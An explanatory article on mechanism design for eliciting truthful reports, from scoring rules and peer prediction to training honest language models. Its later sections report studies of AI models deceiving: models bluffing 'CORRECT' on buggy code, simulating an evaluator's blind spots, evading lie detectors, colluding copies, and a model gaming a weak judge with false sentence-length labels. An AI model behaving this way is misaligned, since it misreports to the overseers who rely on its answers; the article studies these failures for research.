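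The convex curves used for scoring rules help explain why. Let x(p) be the chance that the company expands after a forecast of p, and suppose the manager's stake is either a or the larger amount b. Each stake gives a curve of her expected payoff from honesty against her belief. If honesty is optimal, the slope of each curve at p is the difference between what the company pays her when demand is high and when it is low. The company never asks about her stake, so these payments, and therefore the slopes, are the same for both curves. This means the gap between the curves is constant. The gap equals (b − a)·x(p), the extra value of expansion to the manager with the larger stake, so x(p) can't vary with the forecast.

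The company can avoid this result by asking the manager for her stake as well as her forecast and basing the decision on both. For example, it might expand whenever her stake exceeds a cutoff that depends on the forecast. For any given forecast, reporting a higher stake must not make expansion less likely, and the payments must give her an incentive to report both her stake and her forecast honestly.

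This can be expensive because some decision rules require the company to leave the manager extra profit, which Cowgill calls implementation rent. When beliefs can fall anywhere in the permitted range, the minimum rent is zero exactly when the graph of the cutoff against the forecast never bends upwards. If its preferred cutoff does bend upwards, the company may do better with a different one.

The scheme requires the company to observe demand whether or not it expands, and to exchange payments that the manager values. Both conditions are hard to meet with an AI agent. Nobody learns whether a rejected software change would have worked unless someone tests it. Lovén and Tarkoma also point out that an overseer can't charge an agent that has no budget and whose rewards were set during training.

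### Forecasts that change their outcomes

A forecaster who has no stake in an event can still have a reason to misreport if her forecast affects it. Let f(r) be the probability of the event once she has reported r. A report r is a fixed point if f(r) = r, meaning that the forecast is accurate even after it has affected the event. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use fixed points as their standard of honesty because f(r) is the forecaster's belief after reporting r.

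Every continuous f has at least one fixed point. If raising the forecast by one point always moves the probability by less than some fixed fraction of a point, f has exactly one fixed point. If the forecast has a stronger influence, f can have several. In one of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, a newspaper's AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate.

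For a case with only one fixed point, suppose f(r) = 0.3 + 0.5r. A report of 60% makes the probability exactly 60%, and the forecaster expects a Brier score of −0.24. If she reports 100%, the probability rises to 80% and she expects −0.20. Her expected score for any report is

−(r − f(r))² − f(r)(1 − f(r)) = −0.30 + 0.1r,

so 100% is her best report. It introduces an error that costs 0.04, but it also makes the event more predictable, which reduces the loss from uncertainty from 0.24 to 0.16.

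For a general scoring rule, the slope of the expected score is

G″(r)(f(r) − r) + G′(r)f′(r).

At a fixed point the left-hand term is zero, so a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 can be optimal only if the forecast has no influence there (f′ = 0) or the scoring curve is flat there (G′ = 0). The Brier curve is flat only at 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper rule, there are cases in which the only fixed point is not the best report. They also show that if f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best report is almost never a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1.

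A forecast can also make the event it predicts less likely, for example when a warning of a water shortage persuades people to save water. If f(r) = 0.9 − 0.5r, the honest report is again 60%. The forecaster does slightly better by reporting 57.5%, which raises the probability to 61.25%.

### How large the error can be

The size of the error depends on how strongly the forecast affects the event. Let L be the largest change in the event's probability, in points, that a one-point change in the forecast can cause. For the Brier score and an event that either happens or doesn't, Oesterheld and colleagues' bound on the error of the best report is

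|r − f(r)| ≤ L·|r − ½| ≤ L/2.

If L is below 1, the distance from the single fixed point r* also has a limit:

|r − r*| ≤ L·|r − ½| / (1 − L).

In the example where f(r) = 0.3 + 0.5r, L is 0.5 and the best report is 100%. That report is 20 points above the event's resulting probability and 40 points above the honest report, while the bounds are 25 and 50 points. The bounds are nearly exact when the honest report is just above 50%. The forecaster then scores best by reporting 100%, although the event's probability is only about 75%.

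A different scoring rule can reduce the error. For any smooth rule, the error is at most L times the ratio of |G′| to G″. An exponential rule with G′(r) = e^(Kr) makes this ratio 1/K, so a large K keeps the best report close to a fixed point. With K = 50, the forecaster in the example would report 62% and the event would have a probability of 61%.

The drawback is that the rule penalizes errors extremely unevenly. With K = 50, a small error near 70% is penalized about 22,000 times as heavily as the same error near 50%. A model trained on this rule might learn almost nothing about probabilities near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that keeps the error very small has this kind of unevenness. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for all forecasts with a given degree of influence.

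### Removing the reward for influence

Training can instead treat the outcome as fixed when it adjusts the forecast. A developer observes the probability that followed the last report, trains the model to match it, and repeats. In the example with a fixed point at 60%, a model that starts at 100% would move to 80%, then 70%, then 65%, continuing towards 60%. Programmers can hold the outcome fixed in this way with a "stop-gradient", an instruction to ignore the forecast's effect on the outcome when calculating how to change the model. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several training methods of this kind lead to fixed points under suitable conditions. They find a similar result for prediction markets in which each trader has little influence.

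These methods produce an accurate forecast, but it may not be one that leads to a good outcome. In the bank example, a model that starts slightly below 60% would move towards 10%, and one that starts slightly above would move towards 90%. Both forecasts would be honest, but one of them would probably ruin the bank. The methods also fail if another stage of development rewards influence. Reinforcement learning on the final score would reward it, because the score reflects the forecast's effect on the event.

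Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) propose conditional forecasts. If a forecast affects the outcome only through someone's decision, the forecaster can give a separate probability for each possible decision. A doctor might ask for the chance of recovery under treatment A and under treatment B. Her choice depends on the forecasts, but the chance of recovery under a given treatment doesn't. The method fails if a gloomy forecast also discourages the patient from taking the medicine, because the chance of recovery under that treatment then depends on the forecast.

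Even then, an ordinary proper score can reward a forecaster for steering the decision. Suppose the patient has a 60% chance of recovery under treatment A and a 10% chance under B, and the doctor chooses whichever treatment has the better forecast. An honest forecaster expects a Brier score of −0.24, because the doctor chooses A. If she gives A only a 5% chance but reports B honestly, the doctor chooses B, the forecaster expects a better score of −0.09, and nobody discovers the lie because A is never tried.

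Rubi Hudson has proposed scoring several predictors jointly to remove this reward. Each of two predictors receives its own score minus the other's. If the other predictor is honest about both treatments, steering the doctor towards B raises both scores equally, so it gains nothing. If both predictors lie about A and the doctor follows the more optimistic forecast, either one can gain by honestly reporting 60% for A. The doctor would then choose A, and the honest predictor would expect to outscore the other by (0.60 − 0.05)² ≈ 0.30.

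This argument assumes that the predictors have the same information and that their forecasts affect the patient only through the doctor's choice. It also assumes that they compete. Their scores always add up to zero, so two predictors that cared about their combined score would lose nothing by lying together. Two copies of the same model might do this if both preferred treatment B for some other reason.

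An evaluator who can observe two independent outcomes under the same forecast has the simpler option of scoring it by −(r − x₁)(r − x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The average score is −(r − f(r))², which measures only the error and doesn't reward making the event predictable. In the example where reporting 100% scored higher than honesty, the honest report of 60% now has an expected score of 0, and the report of 100% has an expected score of −0.04. A hospital could use this method for a forecast it gives to many similar patients, but it wouldn't work for an election, which happens only once.

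## Truthful reporting when nobody can check the answer

A scoring rule works by comparing a report with a known outcome, but for many questions the outcome never becomes known. Auctioneers have a similar problem because they can't observe what an object is worth to a bidder, but a second-price auction still makes honest bidding optimal.

Suppose an object is worth $100 to Ann, $70 to Ben and $40 to Cara, and each bids that amount. Ann wins and pays Ben's bid. The price each bidder faces is the highest of the others' bids, which is $70 for Ann and $100 for Ben and Cara. A bidder's own bid only determines whether she buys at that price, and an honest bid makes her buy exactly when she would gain from it. Honest bidding is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the others do.

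This guarantee applies to one bidder at a time. If Ann pays Ben $10 to bid only $40, her price falls by $30, and both of them are better off.

### The revelation principle

In many other auctions, bidders gain by understating what the object is worth to them. Suppose two bidders each have a value equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100, and the winner pays her own bid. If one bidder always bids half her value, the other does best by doing the same. A bidder with a value of $80 then bids $40, wins 80% of the time and expects to gain $32.

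The auctioneer could instead ask the bidders for their values and bid half of each value on their behalf. A bidder who truthfully says "$80" still has an expected gain of $32. If she says "$60", the auctioneer bids $30 for her, which wins 60% of the time and reduces her expected gain to $30. She has no reason to lie, because the auctioneer already lowers her bid by the best amount.

The revelation principle generalises this trick. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing only her own. The principle says that any result a mechanism M produces in equilibrium can also come from a mechanism in which honesty is an equilibrium. To prove it, let sᵢ(θᵢ) be the message that participant i sends in equilibrium when her private information is θᵢ, and define a new mechanism by

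M′(θ₁, …, θₙ) = M(s₁(θ₁), …, sₙ(θₙ)).

Suppose everyone else is honest in M′, but participant i would gain by reporting θ′ instead of θᵢ. Then she would also gain in M by sending sᵢ(θ′) instead of sᵢ(θᵢ), which contradicts the assumption that her strategy was part of an equilibrium. If the original strategies were dominant, the same argument shows that honesty is dominant in M′.

Economists use this result to narrow their search for good mechanisms, but it doesn't show that any particular participant is honest. A language model trained in the original auction might have learned to report half its value. If a developer moved it to the new auction without retraining it, it might still report $40 for an object worth $80, and the auctioneer would bid $20 on its behalf. The designer also has to know how participants lie in the old auction to build the new one, and with a language model that is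 usually what she is trying to find out.

### Paying for a prediction of another report

Unlike a bidder, who wants the object, someone who reviews a product may have no stake in her answer, so the organiser has to create one. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed doing this by comparing reviewers with one another, a method they called peer prediction.

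Paying reviewers to agree with each other doesn't ensure that they report truthfully. "Eliciting Informative Feedback: The Peer-Prediction Method" gives an example in which a product is equally likely to be good or poor. A good product satisfies 85% of its users and a poor one satisfies 45%. A dissatisfied reviewer should think the product is probably poor, but she should still expect a 54% chance that the next reviewer will be satisfied. If she were paid for agreement, she would therefore do better to claim that she was satisfied.

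In peer prediction, each reviewer privately reports her experience. The organiser uses Bayes' rule to turn her report into a forecast of what another reviewer will report. The forecast chance that the other reviewer will report being satisfied is 71% if she reports being satisfied and 54% if she reports being dissatisfied. The organiser scores the forecast against the other reviewer's report using a strictly proper scoring rule. With the logarithmic rule, the scores are as follows.

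| First reviewer's report | Score if the other reports "satisfied" | Score if the other reports "dissatisfied" |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | −0.34 | −1.24 |
| Dissatisfied | −0.62 | −0.77 |

If the other reviewer is honest, a dissatisfied reviewer expects −0.69 from telling the truth and −0.75 from lying. A satisfied one expects −0.60 from telling the truth and −0.67 from lying. Neither has to calculate the probabilities herself if she trusts the organiser to do it correctly.

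The organiser can multiply all the scores by a constant to make trying the product worthwhile. An honest reviewer who tries it averages −0.632, while one who says "satisfied" without trying it averages −0.656. If trying the product costs a reviewer $1, the organiser must pay about $42 per point to cover that.

The method assumes that reviewers' experiences are independent once the product's quality is fixed, and that everyone starts with the same probabilities. Suppose a reviewer privately thought there was a 90% chance that the product was good, and then had a bad experience. She would still think there was a 73% chance that the next reviewer would be satisfied. Because the organiser's forecasts don't reflect her private opinion, she expects a score of −0.58 if she lies and −0.66 if she is honest. Miller and colleagues suggest asking reviewers for their opinions before they try the product,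 and using those opinions in the forecasts.

### Agreeing on an uninformative answer

Honesty is an equilibrium of peer prediction, but it is usually not a dominant strategy. If the other reviewer always says "satisfied", the best reply is also "satisfied", which scores −0.34, while "dissatisfied" scores −0.62. So it is also an equilibrium for both reviewers to always say "satisfied". They then score better than honest reviewers, who average −0.63, and they don't have to try the product. Always saying "dissatisfied" is another equilibrium, but it scores only −0.77.

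Miller and colleagues reduce the reward for collusion by charging each reviewer an amount equal to someone else's score. With at least three reviewers, the organiser can set these charges to make all the payments add up to zero, so the group as a whole can't make money by colluding, though its members can still save themselves the effort of trying the product. Miller and colleagues also suggest waiting until the reports are in before choosing which reviewers to compare, and hiring an outside expert when the pattern of ratings looks suspicious.

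Another approach is to pay only for the improvement in the forecast:

score = ln P(other's report | own report) − ln P(other's report).

If everyone always says "satisfied" and the organiser knows it, the forecast is 100% with or without the report, so the score is 0. Honest reviewers in the example average about 0.015, so honesty now scores higher. This average is the mutual information between the two reports, a measure of how much knowing one helps predict the other.

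The organiser's probabilities have to reflect how reviewers behave. If she kept the original ones, reviewers who always said "satisfied" would score ln(0.71/0.65) ≈ 0.09 and again do better than honest ones. Even with the right probabilities, reviewers who all swapped "satisfied" and "dissatisfied" would score exactly as well as honest ones, because their reports would be just as informative about one another.

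### The Bayesian truth serum

In peer prediction, the organiser must know the relevant probabilities in advance. The method that Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, introduced collects predictions from the respondents instead. Each respondent gives her own answer and predicts how common each answer will be. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than the respondents collectively predicted. In logarithmic form, its score is

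ln(actual share giving the answer / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. Respondents also earn a proper score for the accuracy of their predictions.

The method relies on people treating their own experience as evidence about others' experience. In the product example, satisfied reviewers expect 29% of the others to be dissatisfied, and dissatisfied reviewers expect 46%. If the product is poor, 55% of reviewers will be dissatisfied, while the average prediction will be about 37%. If it is good, 15% will be dissatisfied, while the average prediction will be about 31%.

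A dissatisfied reviewer gives a 79% chance that the product is poor. She therefore expects a score of about 0.15 from answering "dissatisfied" and −0.19 from answering "satisfied", even though she thinks most people will be satisfied. Prelec emphasises that honesty is optimal even for people who believe they are in the minority. The argument still assumes that the others are honest, that there are many of them, and that they all started from the same probabilities.

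### Peer prediction with language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied peer prediction to models with 135 million to 405 billion parameters. Several participant models answer the same question. A separate model, the expert, estimates the probability that one participant would give the exact answer it gave, once without seeing a second participant's answer and once after reading it. The second participant's score is the difference between the two log-probabilities, added up over all the answers it helps to predict. The expert also sees three earlier questions with the participants' answers, so it can learn something about how each participant responds.

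In the paper's example, three participants answer a question about legal evidence, and one of them, Eve, invents a rule about mind readers. The log-probability of another participant's answer is −309.0 before the expert reads Eve's answer and −325.4 afterwards, so Eve loses 16.4 points.

The main theorem assumes that each participant has a private answer, and that all participants and experts agree on the joint probabilities of these answers. If everyone reports honestly, nobody can gain by deviating alone, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected payoff. The proof works because altering an answer by a fixed rule can't make it more informative about the other answers. Ties are possible, so consistently swapping "yes" and "no" can do as well as honesty.

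Another theorem allows participants and experts to start with different probabilities, if all of them come from the same population and their disagreements are limited. Honesty is then approximately optimal when there are enough participants and experts, but the number required can be large. Suppose a question has four possible answers, no answer changes the probability of another by more than a factor of 2.7, and no two models' probabilities differ by more than the same factor. The formula then requires about 1,470 participants and as many experts to guarantee, with 95% probability, that lying gains at most 0.1. The training experiment used four participants and one expert. The method may work well with far fewer models than the formula requires, but experiments are needed to show this.

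In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on deceptive answers and then tried to restore its accuracy, which had been 50.8% before the deceptive training. The participants were four copies of the original model, one of them instructed to deceive, and the expert had only 135 million parameters. The researchers trained the damaged model to prefer high-scoring answers over low-scoring ones, without using the correct answers.

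| Length of deceptive training | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy after recovery | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 steps | 43.1% | 47.7% | 60% |
| 5,000 steps | 37.5% | 44.1% | 50% |
| 7,000 steps | 34.2% | 43.2% | 54% |

This worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly, even though the expert was small. But three of the four participants were honest, so a method that favoured the majority might also have worked.

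### Why a weaker expert can work better

Qiu and colleagues also tested how well the scores distinguished participants instructed to be honest from those instructed to deceive. The scores became more resistant to deception as the participants became larger relative to the expert. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times the expert's size, whereas a model judging answers directly did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size.

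The paper's explanation compares the expert to a juror. A capable juror can work out most of the case alone, so a witness makes little difference, but a weaker juror depends on the witness. An honest witness therefore helps the weaker juror a lot, and a deceptive one does much more harm. This widens the gap between the two witnesses' scores and makes the liar easier to spot.

Each comparison kept the same participants and changed only the expert, so the result can also be described as larger experts doing worse, which is less reassuring. The pattern was also uneven. When one honest and one deceptive copy of Qwen2.5-7B answered the same questions, the honest copy scored higher 79% of the time with a 360-million-parameter expert, 44% with a 3-billion-parameter one and 74% with a 7-billion-parameter one. In a test of whether scores tracked correct answers, the correlation was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter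 expert but −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. When a 7-billion-parameter model judged the answers directly, the correlation was 0.24.

The number of deceivers also mattered. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest models, but two or three deceivers scored better than the honest ones. This happened less with a 360-million-parameter expert, though the results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive. The theorem covers only what one model can gain by deviating alone, so it doesn't rule out several deceivers outscoring the honest models.

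### Models that learned from the same data

Language models from different companies learn from much of the same text. This makes it more plausible that they start with the same probabilities, as the main theorem requires. It also makes them more likely to share mistakes, which breaks the product example's assumption that reviewers err independently. Qiu and colleagues' theorem doesn't need independent errors, because it concerns only whether models report their private answers. If every model has wrongly learned that Saturn has the shortest day, saying so is honest and predicts the other answers very well, so peer prediction will reward it.

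A model that knows more than the other may then have a reason to lie. Suppose it has worked out that the answer is Jupiter but thinks there is a 90% chance that the other model will make a popular error and say Saturn. If the organiser's forecast gives a 70% chance that the other model will repeat whatever this one says, its expected logarithmic score is −1.12 for "Jupiter" and −0.44 for "Saturn".

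Miller and colleagues describe a similar problem on review panels. An economist who knows some computer science may be able to guess what the computer scientists will think of a proposal, and may adjust her own rating accordingly. They recommend asking for each opinion separately, so that the organiser can use all of her relevant knowledge. A language model writing free text can do something similar by answering "Jupiter, although many sources say Saturn". A good enough expert could use the second half of that sentence to predict the other model's mistake.

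Qiu and colleagues partly addressed the concern about similar models by using honest and deceptive versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2 9B. Smaller experts still tended to do better. A simple preference for the majority can't explain this, because there were equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants. But the test measured whether scores could separate models instructed to deceive from those instructed to be honest. A false belief shared by all three families would appear in the honest answers, and the test would not count it as a failure.

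Qiu and colleagues' results vary by subject, which suggests some caution. Average scores correlated strongly with average accuracy in mathematics (0.80), barely at all in the humanities (0.02), and negatively in general knowledge (−0.56). Shared errors are one possible reason. Resistance to deception also tended to be higher in scientific subjects, and the researchers suspect this is because models' starting probabilities differ less there.

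### Keeping a report out of its own answer key

In peer prediction, the other participant's report serves as the answer key. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) studies what happens when a report can influence the key used to score it. An adviser's report should be able to affect the decision. But once the decision, the other reports and any outside evidence are fixed, the answer key that determines her payment should not depend on what she said. Similarly, in a second-price auction, a bid helps determine who wins but never sets the price its bidder pays.

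Suppose an adviser thinks a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and her report will be scored against the ruling of a language model that reads it first. An honest report of 50% has an expected Brier score of −0.25. If reporting 60% persuades the model to rule "true" 60% of the time, the expected score improves to −0.24. The scoring rule is still strictly proper, but it rewards her for predicting a verdict that her own report influences.

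Della Penna measures this leakage by ε, the most it can change the probability of any set of verdicts from its value under a clean label. If the payments for different verdicts differ by at most L, leakage can reduce the advantage of honesty by at most 2Lε. The factor of 2 arises because the verdict can be distorted both when the adviser is honest and when she lies. Under the Brier score, L is 1 and a lie of 20 percentage points lowers her expected payment by 0.04 with a clean label, so the lie remains unprofitable if ε is below 0.02. Smaller lies lower it by less, so less leakage can make them profitable. Scaling up the payments doesn't help, because it multiplies the penalty for lying and the reward for influencing the verdict by the same factor.

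Qiu and colleagues' procedure, as printed, violates this condition in one respect. Each participant also earns points for helping the expert predict that participant's own answer. In the legal example, these make up 24.3 of one participant's 33.8 points. They reward unusual answers, since an answer the expert would never have guessed becomes much easier to predict once the expert has read it. Removing these points would leave the ranking in the example unchanged, and the proofs already exclude them.

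The choice of label also affects how strong the incentive is in a large group. In one of Della Penna's examples, advisers receive independent signals about a yes-or-no fact, and the organiser follows the majority. If payments depend only on the group's decision and the true state of the world, an adviser's report affects their payment only when the others are evenly split. If each signal is right 70% of the time, the probability of an even split is 10% in a group of 11 and about 1 in 77,000 in a group of 101. The advantage of honesty, as a fraction of the payment range, can't exceed these probabilities. If the organiser instead pays each adviser 1 for agreeing with the majority of the others, the advantage is 0.32 in the smaller group and 0.40 in the larger one.

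That label is independent of the adviser's own report, but it doesn't prevent coordination. Advisers in the group of 11 who always said "yes" would agree every time, while honest ones would agree only 66% of the time. The label also doesn't make the advisers' errors independent. If all 11 are copies of one model, each copy's label comes from ten others that probably share its mistakes. Della Penna lists this among the risks of using peers as the answer key.

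If some answers can be checked at a reasonable cost, the organiser can check a random fraction q of cases and base payment in those cases on the result, which reduces the leakage to (1 − q)ε. The choice of cases must not depend on the reports, or advisers will lie where a check is unlikely. Checking against the facts also penalises errors that all the models share, which comparing their answers cannot reliably detect.

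## Why rewarding honest reports need not produce an honest model

A second-price auction gives a bidder a reason to reveal what an object is worth to him, but it doesn't make him honest. He may still lie if a stranger asks him the next day what he would have paid. People who use a language model are like the stranger, because they ask their questions outside the process that rewarded honest reports. This is why Friedl and colleagues treat training an honest system as a different problem from mechanism design.

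Rewards also work differently in training than in an auction. A bidder has fixed goals and works out which bid serves them. A model in training receives nothing it can keep, because the training program uses rewards only to adjust the model's parameters. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes several answers to the same question, and the program makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The same parameters produce the model's answers to every other question, so those answers can change too.

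Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a small coding model to judge Python functions. It could answer "CORRECT", or answer "BUGGY" and give an input on which the function fails. In one run they used only buggy functions, with a reward that on average favoured looking for the bug. Before this training, the model recognised 80% of the correct functions in a separate test. After 30 steps, it called all of them buggy. The training included no correct functions, so the reward had never favoured calling one buggy.

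### The evaluator and the hidden truth

One of the examples in Friedl and colleagues' paper is also a model that checks code. A human engineer labels each program as correct or faulty, and the model earns a reward when its answer matches her label. Let Y be the truth about a program, E the engineer's label and D the model's answer. The reward is

U = 1 if D = E, and 0 otherwise.

The true environment is a causal diagram of how these variables depend on one another, including how the engineer arrives at her labels. The model has its own, possibly wrong, version of this diagram, called its subjective model. Its belief about a program is the probability that the subjective model assigns to each verdict, given the code. Its honest answer is the more probable verdict under that belief.

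A variable is latent for someone who can't observe it directly. When a bug is too subtle for the engineer to notice, the program's correctness is latent for her. It may also be latent for the model, which reads the same code, but the model may be better at inferring it. The truth can affect the reward only through what the engineer notices, so she can't reward the model for catching a bug she missed.

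### When the honest answer is the true one

If the engineer could always recognise the truth, rewarding true answers would also reward honest ones. A model that is 70% sure a program is faulty would then have the best chance of a reward if it said the program was faulty. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the available information settles the answer, an agent above a certain level of capability is honest exactly when it is truthful.

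Their proof relies on Richens and Everitt's theorem that any agent doing nearly as well as possible under many different conditions must have a nearly accurate causal model of its environment. If the agent's expected reward is never more than δ below the best possible, its probabilities are wrong by at most about Cδ, where C is a constant that depends on the environment. The true model gives the right verdict a probability of 1, so the agent gives it at least 1 − Cδ. If Cδ is below one half, the right verdict must be the agent's best guess.

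The condition that the information settles the answer is hard to meet. The referee who relies on linesmen who are 99% accurate doesn't meet it, and no amount of skill would make all his honest calls true. A code checker seems to meet it, because a program's text and specification together determine whether the program is correct, but working this out can take more computation than any real model has. Friedl and colleagues assume that agents make the best possible use of their world models, so the theorem doesn't cover an honest checker that has all the information it needs and still misses a bug.

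### When the evaluator makes predictable mistakes

An engineer's mistakes don't always give the model a reason to be dishonest. Suppose she mislabels a random 10% of programs. A model that is 80% sure a program is correct should expect her to call it correct with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so the honest answer still has the better chance of a reward.

Now suppose she never notices bugs that appear only when two parts of a program run at the same time. A model that finds such a bug can predict that she will approve the program, so it earns more by answering "correct". Friedl and colleagues call a mistake learnable if, given what the agent can see, the evaluator's most probable answer differs from the answer most likely to be true. They call an agent robustly capable if it earns the highest possible expected reward under every set of conditions considered, and they prove that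 every such agent is dishonest if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training.

The proof follows from the reward formula. The agent gets the most reward by matching the engineer's probable label, and a robustly capable agent always maximizes its reward. It also has an accurate model of the world, so it believes the program is faulty. Its answer therefore differs from its belief. Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an evaluation simulator because it gives the answers the evaluator would give.

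This definition covers more than blind spots. Suppose the engineer approves every sound program and a random 40% of faulty ones. The rate is predictable even though nobody can tell which faulty programs she will approve. A model that thinks a program is 60% likely to be faulty should expect her to approve it with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64. It therefore expects more reward for calling the program correct, even though it thinks the program is probably faulty.

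Bottman and Oblomkov studied a similar incentive in actual training. Tests can show that a program is faulty but can't prove that it is correct, so a reward based on tests will pay for "CORRECT" whenever the tests miss a bug. They imitated this by paying an amount b for every "CORRECT", whether or not it was true, and an amount r for "BUGGY" with a working counterexample. If the model finds a working counterexample with probability p when it tries, an honest attempt on a buggy program earns p × r on average, and a bluff earns b. Honesty should therefore survive if

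p × r / b > 1.

Their 3-billion-parameter coding model found a working counterexample in 73.5% of its attempts, so the reward for a counterexample had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for a bluff. The prediction held up fairly well. Across seven combinations of model and task, no run with a ratio above 1 collapsed, which they defined as giving the honest verdict in at most 20% of the cases where a bluff was possible. Both coding models collapsed at a ratio of 0.95 and remained honest at 2, though each result comes from one run. Some runs just below 1 on other tasks recovered because the models got better at supplying the evidence an honest answer required.

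Much larger rewards for counterexamples caused a different problem. At a ratio of 3, the two coding models judged only 45% and 52% of correct programs to be correct. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute this to updates on buggy programs that also changed the verdicts on correct ones. But part of the overclaiming may be a response to the rewards, because at that ratio an uncertain model that maximised its reward would answer "BUGGY" whenever it thought the chance of a bug was above one third.

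### When the evaluator makes no mistakes in training

A careful developer might train the model only on programs that the engineer can label perfectly. Saying whether the program is correct and saying what the engineer would conclude then give the same answer on every training example. The answers differ only when someone later submits a program with a bug that the engineer would miss.

| Program | Engineer's label | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
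|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, used in training | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Obvious bug, used in training | Faulty | Faulty | Faulty |
| Subtle bug, seen after training | Correct | Faulty | Correct |

This table contains most of the proof of Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem. An agent that aims to match the engineer's label, and succeeds under all conditions, earns the highest possible reward in training because all her labels there are true. A training method that may produce any agent with the highest reward may therefore produce this one. Adding harder programs to the training set helps with those programs, but the theorem still applies if training leaves out any conditions under which the engineer would make mistakes.

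The theorem doesn't establish how likely this outcome is. It assumes that the training method is indifferent between capable agents. Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either one. The conclusion depends mostly on this assumption, and the rest of the proof shows that the simulator is among the possible results. The theorem would apply whether a method produced a simulator once in a million runs or almost every time.

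The paper's abstract claims that no training method with feedback based only on behaviour can be certain to produce an honest agent. This goes further than the theorem, because feedback based on behaviour doesn't imply indifference. The feedback can't favour one of two models that give identical answers, but the training algorithm might still reach one of them more easily. In practice, a perfect score in training isn't enough evidence to tell the honest model from the simulator.

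### Other assumptions

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the model describe the world using the same variables. A real model may have no concept that matches what the engineer means by "correct". It might instead represent whether a program will crash and whether the program follows the letter of its specification. When these disagree, as they sometimes will, it would be unclear which yes-or-no answer was honest. The paper leaves this problem for later work.

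The results that rely on an accurate world model require the agent's answer to affect only its reward. A checker whose approval puts software into use violates this condition. The proofs also concern optimal agents, but a real model has limited capacity and may learn whichever strategy is easier.

It isn't obvious which strategy that would be. The simulator has to understand the code and also predict the engineer, which seems to favour honesty. But if she approves everything that passes a few simple tests, predicting her label is much easier than finding out whether the program works. A limited model might learn to imitate her without forming a belief about the bugs she misses. Its wrong answers would then come from a lack of knowledge rather than dishonesty.

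### Does training favour honest answers?

Some evidence suggests that models don't simply copy their evaluator's mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) reports experiments that fine-tuned student models on labels from weaker supervisor models. Larger students agreed with the supervisor's errors less often than smaller students did, even though the training encouraged imitation and the larger students had more capacity for it. A perfect learner would have reproduced every learnable error, so these students fell short of the optimal agents in the theorems.

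This is encouraging, but the researchers used relatively little data, and the effect may not last with more. Early experiments also suggested that students outperformed their supervisor by more when its errors were hard to imitate. If an engineer never notices one well-defined kind of bug, her errors are easy to imitate, and more training on her labels could teach a model to copy them. The result is evidence of a bias against copying complicated errors, which isn't quite the same as a bias towards honesty.

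A developer who could read the model's beliefs could get around the problem by rewarding the model when its answer matched its internal verdict, even on programs that nobody could check. Bottman and Oblomkov found some support for this on a logic task, where the model had to say whether a statement followed from a set of rules. They fitted a probe before training and applied it unchanged to ten models that had since collapsed into bluffing. The probe showed that the models still represented the difference between statements that followed from the rules and statements that didn't, although they had stopped reporting it. Given one of each, the probe scored the statement that followed higher 92 to 99% of the time, depending on the model.

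But the probe's original cutoff no longer worked. It classified 55 to 98% of the statements that didn't follow as following. To choose a new cutoff, a developer would have needed new examples with known answers, which she wouldn't have for questions that nobody can check.

Her probe could also learn the wrong thing from the start, since "this program is correct" and "the engineer would approve this program" agree on every example that the engineer labels correctly. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) acknowledges a related possibility: a model could always rely on a mechanism that departs from the truth only where nobody can supervise it. A model rewarded for satisfying a lie detector may also learn to fool it. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), GRPO produced an honest model when the detector caught 95% of lies and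 a deceptive one when it caught 57%.

Access to a model's internals therefore makes the impossibility theorem easier to avoid, but it does not guarantee honesty. The developer needs a reason to think that her method reads the model's belief about the program rather than its prediction of the label.

### A separate reward for confessions

A single training reward usually has to cover correctness, helpfulness and style as well as honesty, so a model may earn more by hiding a mistake than by admitting it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to give honesty its own reward. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a confession, which lists the instructions the answer should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and mentions any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession for accuracy and completeness.

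The score for honest reporting never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated on a programming test keeps the reward for passing and earns another for admitting that it cheated. This removes the kind of outside incentive that leads an agent to exaggerate when its report determines whether it gets approval.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases. As described, this is a share of all cases, so it doesn't show what share of the misbehaviour went unreported. If the model had misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, 4.4% would mean it failed to confess 22% of its misbehaviour.

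In another experiment, the researchers deliberately used a weak judge to score both the model's task and its confessions. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, and the judge increasingly accepted them. The confessions still became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

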